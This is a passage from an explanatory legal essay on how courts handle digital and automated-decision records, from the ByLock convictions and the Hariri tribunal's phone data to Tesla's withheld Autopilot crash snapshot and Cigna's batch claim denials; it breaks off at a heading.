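In assessing the trial's fairness, the Court applied the same standard to electronic evidence as to any other kind. It did not give defendants an absolute right to the raw data, but it found that withholding the data had put Yalçınkaya at a disadvantage, which the Turkish courts should have offset with other safeguards. Because he could not test the data's integrity and reliability himself, the courts had to examine both with "the most searching scrutiny". They had neither explained why he could not have the data nor dealt with his main objections to it. The Court also considered access to the decrypted ByLock material important for the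 defence. Independent examination, which Yalçınkaya had requested twice, is an obvious way to compensate for withheld data, and it would have addressed the police's concern about other suspects' privacy.

The ruling on punishment without law concerned intent. The Court accepted that using ByLock could suggest some connection with the movement. But the crime was membership of an armed organisation, and the Turkish courts had not explained how merely using the app showed that Yalçınkaya knew of any violent aims, shared them or had submitted to the organisation's hierarchy. In the Court's view, they had assumed what they needed to prove, making users guilty in a "virtually automatic manner". The difficulty of decrypting messages did not justify this.

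The Turkish government replied that the courts had punished Yalçınkaya for membership, and that ByLock was only evidence of it. It cited a 2001 ruling in which the Court of Cassation had treated sending a CV to Hezbollah as evidence of an organic link. The government argued that secretive organisations leave few readable messages, and that nobody without a link to this one could have obtained and used the app. At the hearing, though, it confirmed that it did not know how Yalçınkaya had obtained the app.

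Six judges dissented on this point. They saw the dispute as essentially about evidence, which belonged under the right to a fair trial, and did not think the Turkish courts had changed the definition of the crime. The objection is serious because courts infer intent from conduct all the time, and a log is often the best record of conduct. The majority conceded that it would not normally weigh evidence in this part of the case. But a defendant must be able to argue against an inference, for example by showing that he used the app to chat with a colleague. That argument was unavailable because the Turkish courts treated the content of the messages as irrelevant to guilt. The majority's view therefore seems better.

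### Demirhan, Yasak and the retrials

The Court called the problem systemic. About 8,500 similar applications were pending, and the Turkish authorities had identified around 100,000 ByLock users, according to the European Court of Human Rights' press release, *Grand Chamber judgment Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). Turkey's justice minister, Yılmaz Tunç, said the Court had shown it could not rule impartially, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye criticizes ECtHR for overstepping authority in FETÖ ruling*.

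In July 2025 the Court applied the same reasoning to 239 more people in *Demirhan and Others v. Türkiye*. It again found violations of the right to a fair trial and the rule against punishment without law, and said the most appropriate remedy was to reopen the criminal cases of those who asked.

The Grand Chamber considered intent again on 5 May 2026 in *Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026), a case about Şaban Yasak's earlier work in the movement's education network. It held that the Turkish courts had not established that Yasak knew the movement had become what they considered a terrorist organisation. The vote was 11 to 6, and the judgment reversed a 2024 decision by a smaller panel of the Court, according to the European Criminal Bar Association's *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026). The requirement to prove each person's knowledge therefore applies whatever the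 kind of evidence.

Turkish courts have reopened most of the cases put to them, but few of those cases have ended. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026) reports the Turkish government's figures for applicants in four judgments from 2025, including Demirhan. Courts had granted 1,499 of 1,598 retrial requests, but by 7 October 2026 only 24 of those cases had ended in a final acquittal, and the rest were still before trial or appeal courts. In early December the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe body that supervises compliance with the Court's judgments, again called on Turkey to correct the flaws in these convictions.

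## Digital records in international criminal courts

In Yalçınkaya's case, the European Court of Human Rights reviewed how Turkish courts had handled server data. International criminal courts try people themselves, so their judges must decide how much weight to give digital evidence. The permanent one, the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression under a treaty called the Rome Statute.

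### How the ICC admits digital evidence

Article 69(4) of the Rome Statute lets the judges rule on the relevance or admissibility of any evidence. They consider its probative value (how much it helps to prove or disprove a fact) and any prejudice it might cause to a fair trial or to a fair evaluation of a witness's testimony. The article sets no special conditions for electronic files, and the Court's rules allow judges to assess all evidence freely. Many trial chambers recognise an item as submitted and decide how much weight to give it when they write the judgment. This avoids long arguments about each file, but the parties may not learn how the judges assessed a disputed record until then.

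The International Criminal Court's *Unified Technical protocol (“E-court Protocol”)* (2020) governs the form in which parties submit electronic evidence. It prescribes metadata for each file, including its source and a chronological chain of custody. The submitting party fills in these fields, so a complete custody entry does not prove that anyone handled the file properly.

According to Contrario ICL's *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC* (2026), the International Criminal Court has largely failed to adopt the forensic practices of cryptographic checks, write-blocked copying and reproducible methods, even though the parties before it may have the skill and motive to manipulate evidence.

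Judges at the International Criminal Court have often relied on corroboration to assess digital records. In 2016 the Court convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba and four associates of corruptly influencing witnesses. The prosecution used phone companies' records alongside recordings of intercepted calls. The Leiden Guidelines' *Call Data Records*, a digest of rulings from Leiden University, lists the judges' reasons for accepting the phone records without further testimony. Some carried the company's watermark, they matched the recordings, an expert explained their origin, and the case file documented their custody. Corroboration is a sensible test when two independent records describe the same call, but it offers little help when there is only one record, as will often be the case with an operator's decision log.

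### Phone records in the Hariri case

On 14 February 2005 a bomb in Beirut killed Lebanon's former prime minister, Rafik Hariri, and 21 other people. News agencies then received calls directing them to a tree, where a video had been left of a man falsely claiming responsibility. A United Nations commission investigated until 2009, when the Special Tribunal for Lebanon took over. The tribunal was an international court near The Hague that applied Lebanese criminal law. It tried five men in their absence, in a case named after one of them, Salim Ayyash.

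Most of the prosecution's evidence was call data records. Phone companies make one for every call or text so they can bill their customers. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon (2015) explained that each record gives the two numbers, the date, time and duration, the handset's unique number, and the cells, or antenna areas, that the phone used at the start and end of the call. It does not include what anyone said.

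The phone companies had no stake in the case when they made these records, a considerable advantage over a log kept by a suspect. But the files covered every mobile call and text in Lebanon from 2003 to 2010. They contained billions of entries, written as long strings of numbers and symbols, and no judge could have read them.

The prosecution therefore produced call sequence tables. Each lists one phone's calls in order over a chosen period, with the other number, the time, the handset and the cells. The Oneissi Defence's *Oneissi Consolidated Response to the Prosecution Motions* (2015) describes how the prosecution made them:

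1. The companies supplied the records in batches over several years.
2. The prosecution loaded them into a database.
3. Its staff filtered the data and removed calls that they considered irrelevant.
4. They deleted duplicates, and removed or corrected errors by referring to other material.

### The defence's challenge to the tables

Hussein Oneissi's lawyers argued that the tables the prosecution had made from the companies' data were its own "work product" and no longer the companies' business records. They said the tables' reliability depended on how the companies had recorded and exported the data, who had held it since, and how the prosecution had converted it. The prosecution had supplied almost no information about the companies' hardware and software. As far as the lawyers could tell, nobody had secured a reference copy of the data before 2010, five years into the investigation.

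They had also compared the table for the phone attributed to Oneissi with the prosecution's database. The table lacked 63 calls and texts that were in the database, and 273 numbers that had been in contact with the phone. It contained ten calls that were not in the database. Deliberate filtering could explain the missing entries but not the ten additional calls. Those may have come from another source, but only someone who had built the table could confirm this.

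In May 2015 the trial judges declined to admit the tables until at least one witness had testified about how the prosecution had collected, stored and processed the data. They admitted tables in October 2016, after analysts had described their method and how they checked each other's work and corrected errors. The person who ran the database also testified. The judges never admitted the raw records, which they considered useless in that form.

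The same discipline applied to the defence. In the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Prosecutor v Ayyash et al* (2018), defence lawyers answered an objection to one of their tables by pointing to a memorandum on how they had made it. They argued that the other side could use the memorandum to check the table against the underlying records, and had found no contradiction. Yalçınkaya's lawyer could not have checked the one-page ByLock report in this way.

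Oneissi's lawyers also objected to the transfer of the data, which gave investigators the records of nearly everyone who used a phone in Lebanon over eight years without a judge's approval. The trial judges found the transfer lawful because UN Security Council resolutions authorised it and the investigation needed it. The defence had a fair point about scale, but the prosecution's theory depended on finding groups of phones that operated as closed networks, and investigators can hardly do that without searching the records of people they do not yet suspect.

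The Appeals Chamber upheld the ruling in July 2015, with Judge Baragwanath dissenting. It accepted that the right to privacy protected the records, but held that a judge's approval is only one way of keeping an intrusion proportionate. In this case the companies had collected the data for billing, the investigators wanted it for a crime that had already happened, and few people had access to it.

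### Who was using the phone called Green 071

The tables could show that two phones had been in contact, but to convict anyone, the prosecution also had to show who was using them. It grouped the phones by colour and argued that the green ones had coordinated the attack. One of these, Green 071, was registered to an Assaf Jamal Mohammad, but the prosecution said its user was Hassan Merhi.

The prosecution compared the movements of Green 071 with those of two other phones that it attributed to Merhi. An expert, J.E. Philips, found 40 occasions between September 2004 and February 2005 when one person could have been carrying Green 071 and one of the other phones. He would not say from cell data alone that two phones had the same user, but another prosecution witness, Andrew Donaldson, was willing to. Donaldson thought that the user worked near a cell called SFEIR3 and lived near another called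 BRAJNE2, because Green 071 and one of the phones attributed to Merhi both mostly used SFEIR3 by day and BRAJNE2 by night.

The trial judges saw no such pattern. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Appeal Judgment* (2022) found that they were entitled to define night differently from Donaldson, but that they then miscounted.

| Who counted | Hours treated as night | Night-time uses of SFEIR3 |
|---|---|---|
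| Donaldson | 20:00 to 10:00 | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Trial judges | 18:00 to 06:00 | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Appeal judges | 18:00 to 06:00 | 6 of 20 (30%) |

The appeal judges made a second correction, to the estimated area in which a caller could have been. Phone companies draw maps that predict which cell will serve each place, and a witness familiar with the Alfa network's maps put their accuracy at 60 to 70 per cent. The trial judges took this to mean that a cell might cover an area about 96 per cent larger than the map showed, which is the effect of increasing a circle's radius by 40 per cent (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96). But the witness had given the example of a cell with a predicted reach of 200 metres whose true reach might be 230 metres at most, which makes the area only about 32 per cent larger. The appeal judges settled on a maximum of roughly 30 per cent.

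The difference mattered for the afternoon of the bombing. Using the larger areas, the trial judges had concluded that the phones were too remote in time and distance to place Oneissi at the payphones used for the false claim, or at the tree. They had also worried that the networks were overloaded after the explosion. An overloaded cell can pass a call to a neighbouring one, which then appears in the record. The appeal judges did not think this made that day's records unreliable for finding someone's general location.

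In August 2020 the trial judges convicted Ayyash and acquitted Merhi, Oneissi and a third man. (The fifth accused had been killed in Syria in 2016.) In March 2022 the appeal judges convicted Merhi and Oneissi. After weighing the counts together with Merhi's contacts and the other evidence, they found beyond reasonable doubt that he had used Green 071. They worked from the same phone records as the trial judges, so both sides needed to be able to redo the judges' arithmetic. The prosecution found the counting error because the underlying exhibit was available.

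A phone's movements over several months can show whose it was, but somebody else could have borrowed it for one call. The Council on Foreign Relations noted after the trial that there was little or no proof of who was holding a phone for any particular call. The accused had a right to a retrial if they appeared, and could have contested the attribution there. They never appeared, and all three convicted men were still at large when the tribunal closed in 2023, according to UN News' *Justice served* (2023).

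### The Berkeley Protocol

Much evidence of war crimes now comes from social media, where investigators have neither the original device nor the company's server. In 2020, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley released the *Berkeley Protocol*, a guide to collecting such material so that courts can use it. It warns that courts cannot regard material as reliable if investigators collected or preserved it by unsound methods.

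Suppose that a resident posts a video of a shelled clinic. An investigator following the Protocol would work roughly like this:

1. **Capture.** Save the video file itself, the full web address, an image of the whole page, the page's source code, and surrounding material such as comments and the uploader's profile.
2. **Hash.** Compute a hash of each captured file immediately.
3. **Record the collector's steps.** Note who made the capture, when, from which internet address and with which online account, as well as the searches that led to the post.
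4. **Preserve.** Store the evidential copy, log access to it and analyse a duplicate.
5. **Verify.** Check who uploaded the video and whether it is older than claimed, and compare landmarks with satellite images.

The Protocol treats verification as a separate phase because someone could have staged or edited the video before posting it. Speed also matters because the platform or the uploader may delete the post within hours.

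In July 2025 the ICC considered similar material when it convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, leaders of the Anti-Balaka militias in the Central African Republic. According to Opinio Juris' *Digital Evidence Before the ICC* (2025), the judges recognised about 943 Facebook items as formally submitted. The items included screenshots of posts visible on users' profiles, which the Protocol covers, and private messages, which an open source investigator could not have collected. The prosecution used Facebook exchanges to support its claims about where Ngaïssona had been and his role as a coordinator.

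The case therefore shows that such material can withstand a contested trial, but it did not test the Protocol's own steps. The evidence also included about 104 items of call data, used to prove who had been in contact and when. At a hearing in March 2024, a defence expert agreed with the prosecutor that extracts like these are an extremely limited portion of what phone companies keep, according to the transcript from the International Criminal Court (2024). A party relying on an extract should expect questions about the records left out.

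### What a commander must have known

The Facebook messages helped to show what Ngaïssona did. International law can also hold leaders responsible for crimes they did not order, and the dispute in those cases is often about what they knew. Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets different tests for military commanders and civilian superiors.

| | Military commander | Civilian superior |
|---|---|---|
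| Knowledge | Knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that forces were committing or about to commit crimes | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated this |
| Control | Effective command or authority over the forces | The crimes concerned activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control |
| Failure | Did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes, or to refer them for investigation | The same |

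For both military commanders and civilian superiors, the crimes must also result from the superior's failure to exercise proper control. The "should have known" test for commanders resembles negligence, while the "conscious disregard" test for civilians resembles recklessness, so a prosecutor has more to prove against a defence minister than against a general. The textbook *Forms of responsibility in international criminal law* describes the civilian test as the higher standard. A general who never asked for reports may be guilty because a competent commander would have asked, but a minister who received no clear information has a defence.

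### Lavender and the Israeli military's denials

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza (Fortune, 2024). Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, gives the reported figures as 37,000 potential targets and a known error rate of 10 per cent. According to The Conversation, one source described spending 20 seconds on each target and acting as a "rubber stamp".

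The military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. *Expedient or Reckless* (Elliott 2024) contrasts this account with the opposing one. The two are partly compatible, because a rule can require independent checks that officers barely make. Only records of the checks could show whether this happened.

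Even if the reports are right, a commander's awareness of the error rate would not by itself satisfy Article 28. The commander's subordinates must also have committed a crime, and the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. An officer who honestly but mistakenly believes that a flagged man is a fighter lacks that intent. A prosecutor could answer that officers who knew one target in ten was wrong, and approved targets without real checks, knew that they would be attacking civilians. The defence would reply that all intelligence contains errors and that the law requires feasible precautions, not certainty. No international court appears to have decided this question for AI recommendations.

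The prosecutor would then have to connect the commander to those crimes. If the commander had been told that officers were approving the system's output without checking it, that information would clearly be about the subordinates' conduct. Being told only that the system made mistakes might still count under "should have known", because it would give a competent commander a reason to ask about the checks.

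The following records would help to show what the commander had been told:

| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Test report, with the sample, the number of errors, the system's version and the date | What the military had measured | Whether the commander received it |
| Briefing paper, distribution list and minutes | Which figure the commander was given, and when | Whether the commander understood it |
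| Order approving the system, and later changes to its settings | Who accepted the risk, and on what conditions | Whether officers met the conditions |
| Log of recommendations, reviews and rejections | Whether officers were making real checks | Whether anyone reported the results upwards |
| Reports of mistaken strikes, with the date each arrived | When warnings reached headquarters | Whether the system had caused the mistake |

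The briefing should contain the measurements as well as the percentage. "Ten per cent error" could mean that one in ten people on the list did not belong there, or about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. It could also mean that the system missed one militant in ten, which would endanger nobody on the list. A commander who received only the percentage could plausibly claim to have understood it the second way.

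### Secrecy and official positions on traceability

These records, if they exist, are almost certainly classified. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military gives full access to its systems. The ICC has few means of compelling such access. Article 72 of the Rome Statute allows even member states to withhold documents on national security grounds, and Israel is not a member and disputes the Court's jurisdiction over Gaza.

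The judges may draw inferences from a state's refusal to disclose, but the prosecution still has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a missing briefing will usually help the accused. It can also hurt them, because a commander who was told that the error rate was 1 per cent would want that briefing in court, and the state would decide whether to release it.

Governments have accepted traceability in principle. In 2020 the US Defense Department made it one of five ethical principles for AI, calling for auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. NATO included explainability and traceability in its principles of responsible use in 2021. More than 50 states have endorsed a US-led political declaration of 2023, which is not legally binding and calls for documentation that the relevant defence personnel can understand and audit.

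These commitments are mainly about how a military builds and understands its systems, and the intended auditors are its own personnel. An army could meet all three commitments and keep every record in the table above without showing any of those records to a court.

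## The Key Largo Tesla crash: the manufacturer held the data

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the crucial record reached the court only after the victims' side recovered it from the wrecked car. Tesla had received a copy within minutes of the crash but later told the victims' lawyers that it did not have one.

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a 2019 Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, engaged. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. At about 62 mph the car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries.

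Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee and sued Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes their two main theories, that drivers could engage Autopilot on roads it was not built for and that Autopilot did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention. Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash.

### From the car to Tesla's servers

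After a serious crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer packs video and other data into a single file, which the company calls a snapshot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car normally compresses the file and sends it to Tesla, whose servers unpack it and spread the contents across a storage system. Staff can find the contents by searching for the index number of either the car's Autopilot computer or the trip.

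McGee's car sent its snapshot within about three minutes. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy, according to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. Unlinking marks a file for deletion, but the data can survive until the computer overwrites it. This was standard practice for Teslas, and it left the company with the only copy that anyone could open without specialist help.

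What happened to the copy on Tesla's servers is less clear. A manager on the company's Autopilot team testified that someone there had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it from the central database. Judge Beth Bloom, who heard the case, found that Tesla had possessed the data on its servers all along. Both accounts could be true if someone removed the package but the files unpacked from it survived elsewhere.

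### What Tesla told the police

About a month after the crash, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol asked Tesla for data. Riso testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and dictated what to put in a letter instead (Electrek, *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs*, 2025). Tesla sent the owner's manual and data from the car's touchscreen system, including call logs, but not the snapshot.

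In June 2019 Riso took the touchscreen unit and the Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre, where one of the company's lawyers had arranged a meeting. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him it was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that the computer had been running during the visit.

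Switching on the computer was risky because it would start automatic processes, such as software updates, that could have overwritten the unlinked snapshot. Riso testified that he never let the evidence out of his sight. His chain of custody was therefore sound, but he could not see what changes the computer was making to its memory.

### What Tesla told the plaintiffs, and how they found the file

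Starting in May 2023, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data and the augmented video, which Tesla makes from a snapshot to show what the car detected and planned to do. Tesla searched its servers and found footage from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs. It found no entry under either index number, so it concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. At a hearing in May 2024, it told the court that it had already handed over all the log data it had.

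In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two units from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. The plaintiffs brought in a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, and that he had strongly opposed this. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for his access to the data.

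In October 2024, he searched a forensic copy of the unit's memory and found the unlinked data within minutes. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Over the next few days, he made the augmented video that Tesla had said it could not produce.

The receipt mattered as much as the video, because without it Tesla could have kept saying that the upload had failed, and the plaintiffs could not have shown otherwise.

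### Tesla's explanation and the judge's finding

Tesla admitted it had held the data from the beginning but denied hiding it. It said it had searched diligently and made a reasonable mistake, or at worst a negligent one. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy", and told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden evidence so helpful to its case.

The plaintiffs did not believe this. They argued that Tesla had steered Riso away from the snapshot and later tried to delete or overwrite it, and they asked Bloom to decide the case in their favour without a trial. In April 2025 she refused. She was not persuaded that Tesla had wilfully withheld data or tried to destroy it, and by then, three months before trial, the plaintiffs had everything they had asked for. But she held that Tesla had negligently failed to find the file, and ordered it to pay the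 plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data.

An index search that finds nothing shows only that the index has no entry. Tesla had found other recordings of the same crash on its servers, which might have prompted a wider search. A mistake is still believable, and a judge who had read the depositions accepted that it was possible. In a separate Florida case, a judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had deliberately disregarded orders to hand over documents, according to CleanTechnica (2025). That ruling concerned testing documents, so it is weak evidence about this snapshot.

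### What the data showed about the driver and the car

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists undisputed facts about the crash. McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode a 45 mph limit in Autopilot's cruise control. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display showed a message that cruise control would not brake. The car then detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning of them and never applied its emergency brakes.

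Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact. At a steady 62 mph, the distances in the evidence translate into these times:

| Event | Distance from impact | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| McGee could have seen the junction, by his own account | At least 1,000 feet (305 m) | 11 seconds |
| Radar detected the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | Over 350 feet (107 m) | 3.8 seconds |
| The augmented video shows the car detecting a vehicle | About 170 feet (52 m) | 1.9 seconds |
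| Autopilot shuts off, with a visual alert | About 150 feet (46 m) | 1.65 seconds |
| The augmented video shows the car detecting a pedestrian | About 116 feet (35 m) | 1.3 seconds |

Both sides used the video. Smith said it showed that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react, and the plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed the car failing to warn McGee that the road was ending. Both readings are fair, though the plaintiffs' expert never said conclusively that the emergency brakes should have come on.

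The dispute also depended on what Tesla had known about the driver, McGee. A driver who ignored enough warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until the driver put the car into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the trip that ended in the crash. Tesla had recorded them but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot. The records show that Tesla could have noticed the strikeouts, though not that any employee had read about them.

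### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to about $243 million.

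Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, partly because of the evidence about the missing snapshot. It argued that what a company does with data after a crash cannot make a car defective. Bloom had ruled during the trial that this evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. Tesla quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who had told the press that the jury awarded punitive damages in response to a cover-up. If the expert was right, the jurors punished Tesla for something Bloom had not found to be deliberate. This seems to be a serious objection, although nobody knows how the jurors reasoned.

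Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, saying that the evidence more than supported the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages. Florida's attorney general also backed the appeal, according to Electrek. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated on 9 July, lists the appeal as pending.

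### Two recorders defined by regulation

Tesla designed the snapshot for its own purposes. Regulators have defined two other recorders for vehicles, and they store much less.

An event data recorder stores a few seconds of data on a vehicle's motion around a crash. US rule 49 CFR Part 563 does not require carmakers to fit one, but it sets the minimum data that recorders in light vehicles must store. This includes speed, accelerator position and brake use over the five seconds before the crash, the force of the impact, whether the driver wore a seat belt, and when the airbags deployed. In December 2024 the US road safety regulator extended the five seconds to 20 for future models.

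The required fields do not include whether a driver-assistance system was on. For McGee's crash, they would have accurately shown that he pressed the accelerator and did not brake, but that covers only Tesla's side of the case.

The data storage system for automated driving comes from UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020. The regulation covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car themselves under set conditions and ask the driver to take over when necessary. The recorder must log:

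- activation of the system
- deactivation, and whether the driver used the off switch, the steering wheel, the brake or the accelerator
- each transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over, and the reason for it, such as a planned motorway exit, a system failure or an unresponsive driver
- any moment when the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
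- the signal that triggers the event data recorder
- a detected collision
- the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the system brings the car to a stop because the driver has not taken over
- a severe failure of the system or the vehicle

Each entry includes the date and the time to within a second, and investigators must be able to tell which software version was running. When several entries share a timestamp, the record must preserve their order.

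As adopted, the regulation set no minimum number of entries. The manufacturer must document the storage capacity, and when the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries first. According to a footnote, a figure of 2,500 timestamps, equivalent to six months of use, was under consideration. The data must survive a severe crash, and the manufacturer must protect them against manipulation and explain how to read them.

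This log shows who was driving because it records the time of every transfer of control. Suppose a car asks its driver to take over (a "transition demand") at 18:31:40, the driver takes the wheel at 18:31:46, and the car crashes at 18:31:52. The driver was in control for the last six seconds. If the driver had taken the wheel at 18:31:51, the log would still show the driver in control, but a court would want to know whether one second was enough to avoid the crash. The court can consider that question because the log also records the transition demand.

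The log doesn't record what the sensors detected, what the display showed or who was in the driver's seat. It shows that the driver was inattentive only if this caused a transition demand. It would not have covered McGee's car, because the regulation does not apply to driver assistance and the United States does not use UN vehicle regulations. The driver was legally responsible throughout under Autopilot, so the argument was about whether the system had encouraged him to stop watching the road. A list of handovers could not have settled that, but the strikeouts and the snapshot were useful evidence.

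### Who should hold a copy

Tesla, the defendant, designed the record, kept it on its own servers and owned the software that turned it into a video. A company in that position can damage the other side's case without any bad intent, because outsiders cannot tell an honest failed search from a dishonest one. Courts can penalise a party that loses evidence, but only after someone discovers that the evidence existed.

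One remedy is to leave a copy with the user. The plaintiffs' experts recovered the whole snapshot only because nothing had overwritten the copy that the car had marked for deletion. The car should have kept that copy, and storing it would cost little. Part 563 already requires event data recorders to lock the data from a crash in which the airbags deploy. However, the user may also have something to hide, and McGee had as much reason as Tesla to want some of these data lost. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo needed the file most, but they had never owned the car. Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the contents of an event data recorder belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to access them. Germany's Road Traffic Act helps victims more by requiring the keeper of a car with highly automated driving to have the handover data passed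 to third parties who need them for a claim after an accident.

In the invented benefits case, the claimant never uses the fraud-detection system, but she has the strongest reason to keep its record of her case. The agency could send her a copy of her log entry with the letter saying her payment has been stopped.

A second remedy is to deposit the file with a third party, such as a regulator or an independent trustee, on upload. This protects against both the manufacturer and the driver, but it is expensive and creates a large store of video and location data that thieves or governments might want. A cheaper version would deposit only a receipt containing the file's name, its hash and the time it arrived. The receipt could not replace a lost file, but Riso would have learned from it in May 2019 that there was a snapshot to ask for, and that would probably have been enough.

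Neither remedy works if only the manufacturer can read the file. Part 563 requires manufacturers to ensure that a tool for reading their event data recorders is commercially available, but the plaintiffs needed a hacker to read the snapshot. If manufacturers published the format, any competent expert could read the file, and an expert for the other side could repeat the analysis. A court could limit the sensitive parts to experts bound by confidentiality, since manufacturers can reasonably object that a full description might expose trade secrets or help attackers. The need has grown since the trial. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening access to crash data, and that he could not extract the file from a similar crash today.

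## Health insurance denials: proving that a person reviewed the output

In the Key Largo case, McGee was legally responsible for the car throughout, and the jury had to divide the blame. In US lawsuits over health insurance denials, the parties disagree about who made the decision. The insurer says a doctor refused the claim. The patient says software refused it and a doctor merely signed, which would also put a doctor's name on the denial.

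The answer matters because insurance policies often promise, and some laws require, that a clinician will decide whether a treatment is medically necessary.

### Cigna's PxDx system

Cigna is one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system relies on a list of which diagnoses justify which tests and treatments. If a bill pairs a test with a diagnosis that is not listed for that test, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

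In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal Cigna documents that the company's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records and signed denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

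Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

### Turning time stamps into review time

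In the invented benefits case, the system flagged the claim at 14:07 and the officer stopped the payment at 14:09. If the log records only whole minutes, the gap was between one and three minutes. The officer could have spent at most that long reviewing the flag, and may have spent some of it on the phone.

For a batch of claims, an investigator divides the time between opening and denying them by the number of claims. A doctor who opens 50 claims at 10:00:00 and denies them all at 10:01:00 has spent at most 1.2 seconds on each, on average.

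ProPublica does not explain how the average in Cigna's documents was calculated, and Cigna disputes it. Cigna's monthly scorecards on its doctors provide a separate check. According to the scorecards, Cheryl Dopke, who signed van Terheyden's first denial, rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those months had about 40 working days, so she denied an average of about 3,000 claims a day.

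| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds per claim | About 1 hour of work a day |
| 1 minute per claim | About 50 hours of work a day |
| 8 hours a day spent only on these claims | At most 9.5 seconds per claim |

The last row does not use the disputed 1.2-second average, so even if that figure is wrong, Dopke could not have averaged much more than nine seconds without working longer hours. The calculation depends on what the scorecard counted. The column heading was just "PxDx", but former doctors said the figures were total denials. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them.

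An average review time also doesn't show how long doctors spent on each claim. At an average of 1.2 seconds, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. In the same time, doctors could have spent a minute on each of 6,000 claims and no time on the other 294,000. A patient who wants to show that nobody read their claim therefore needs the review time for that claim, or at least for its batch.

### Cigna's answer

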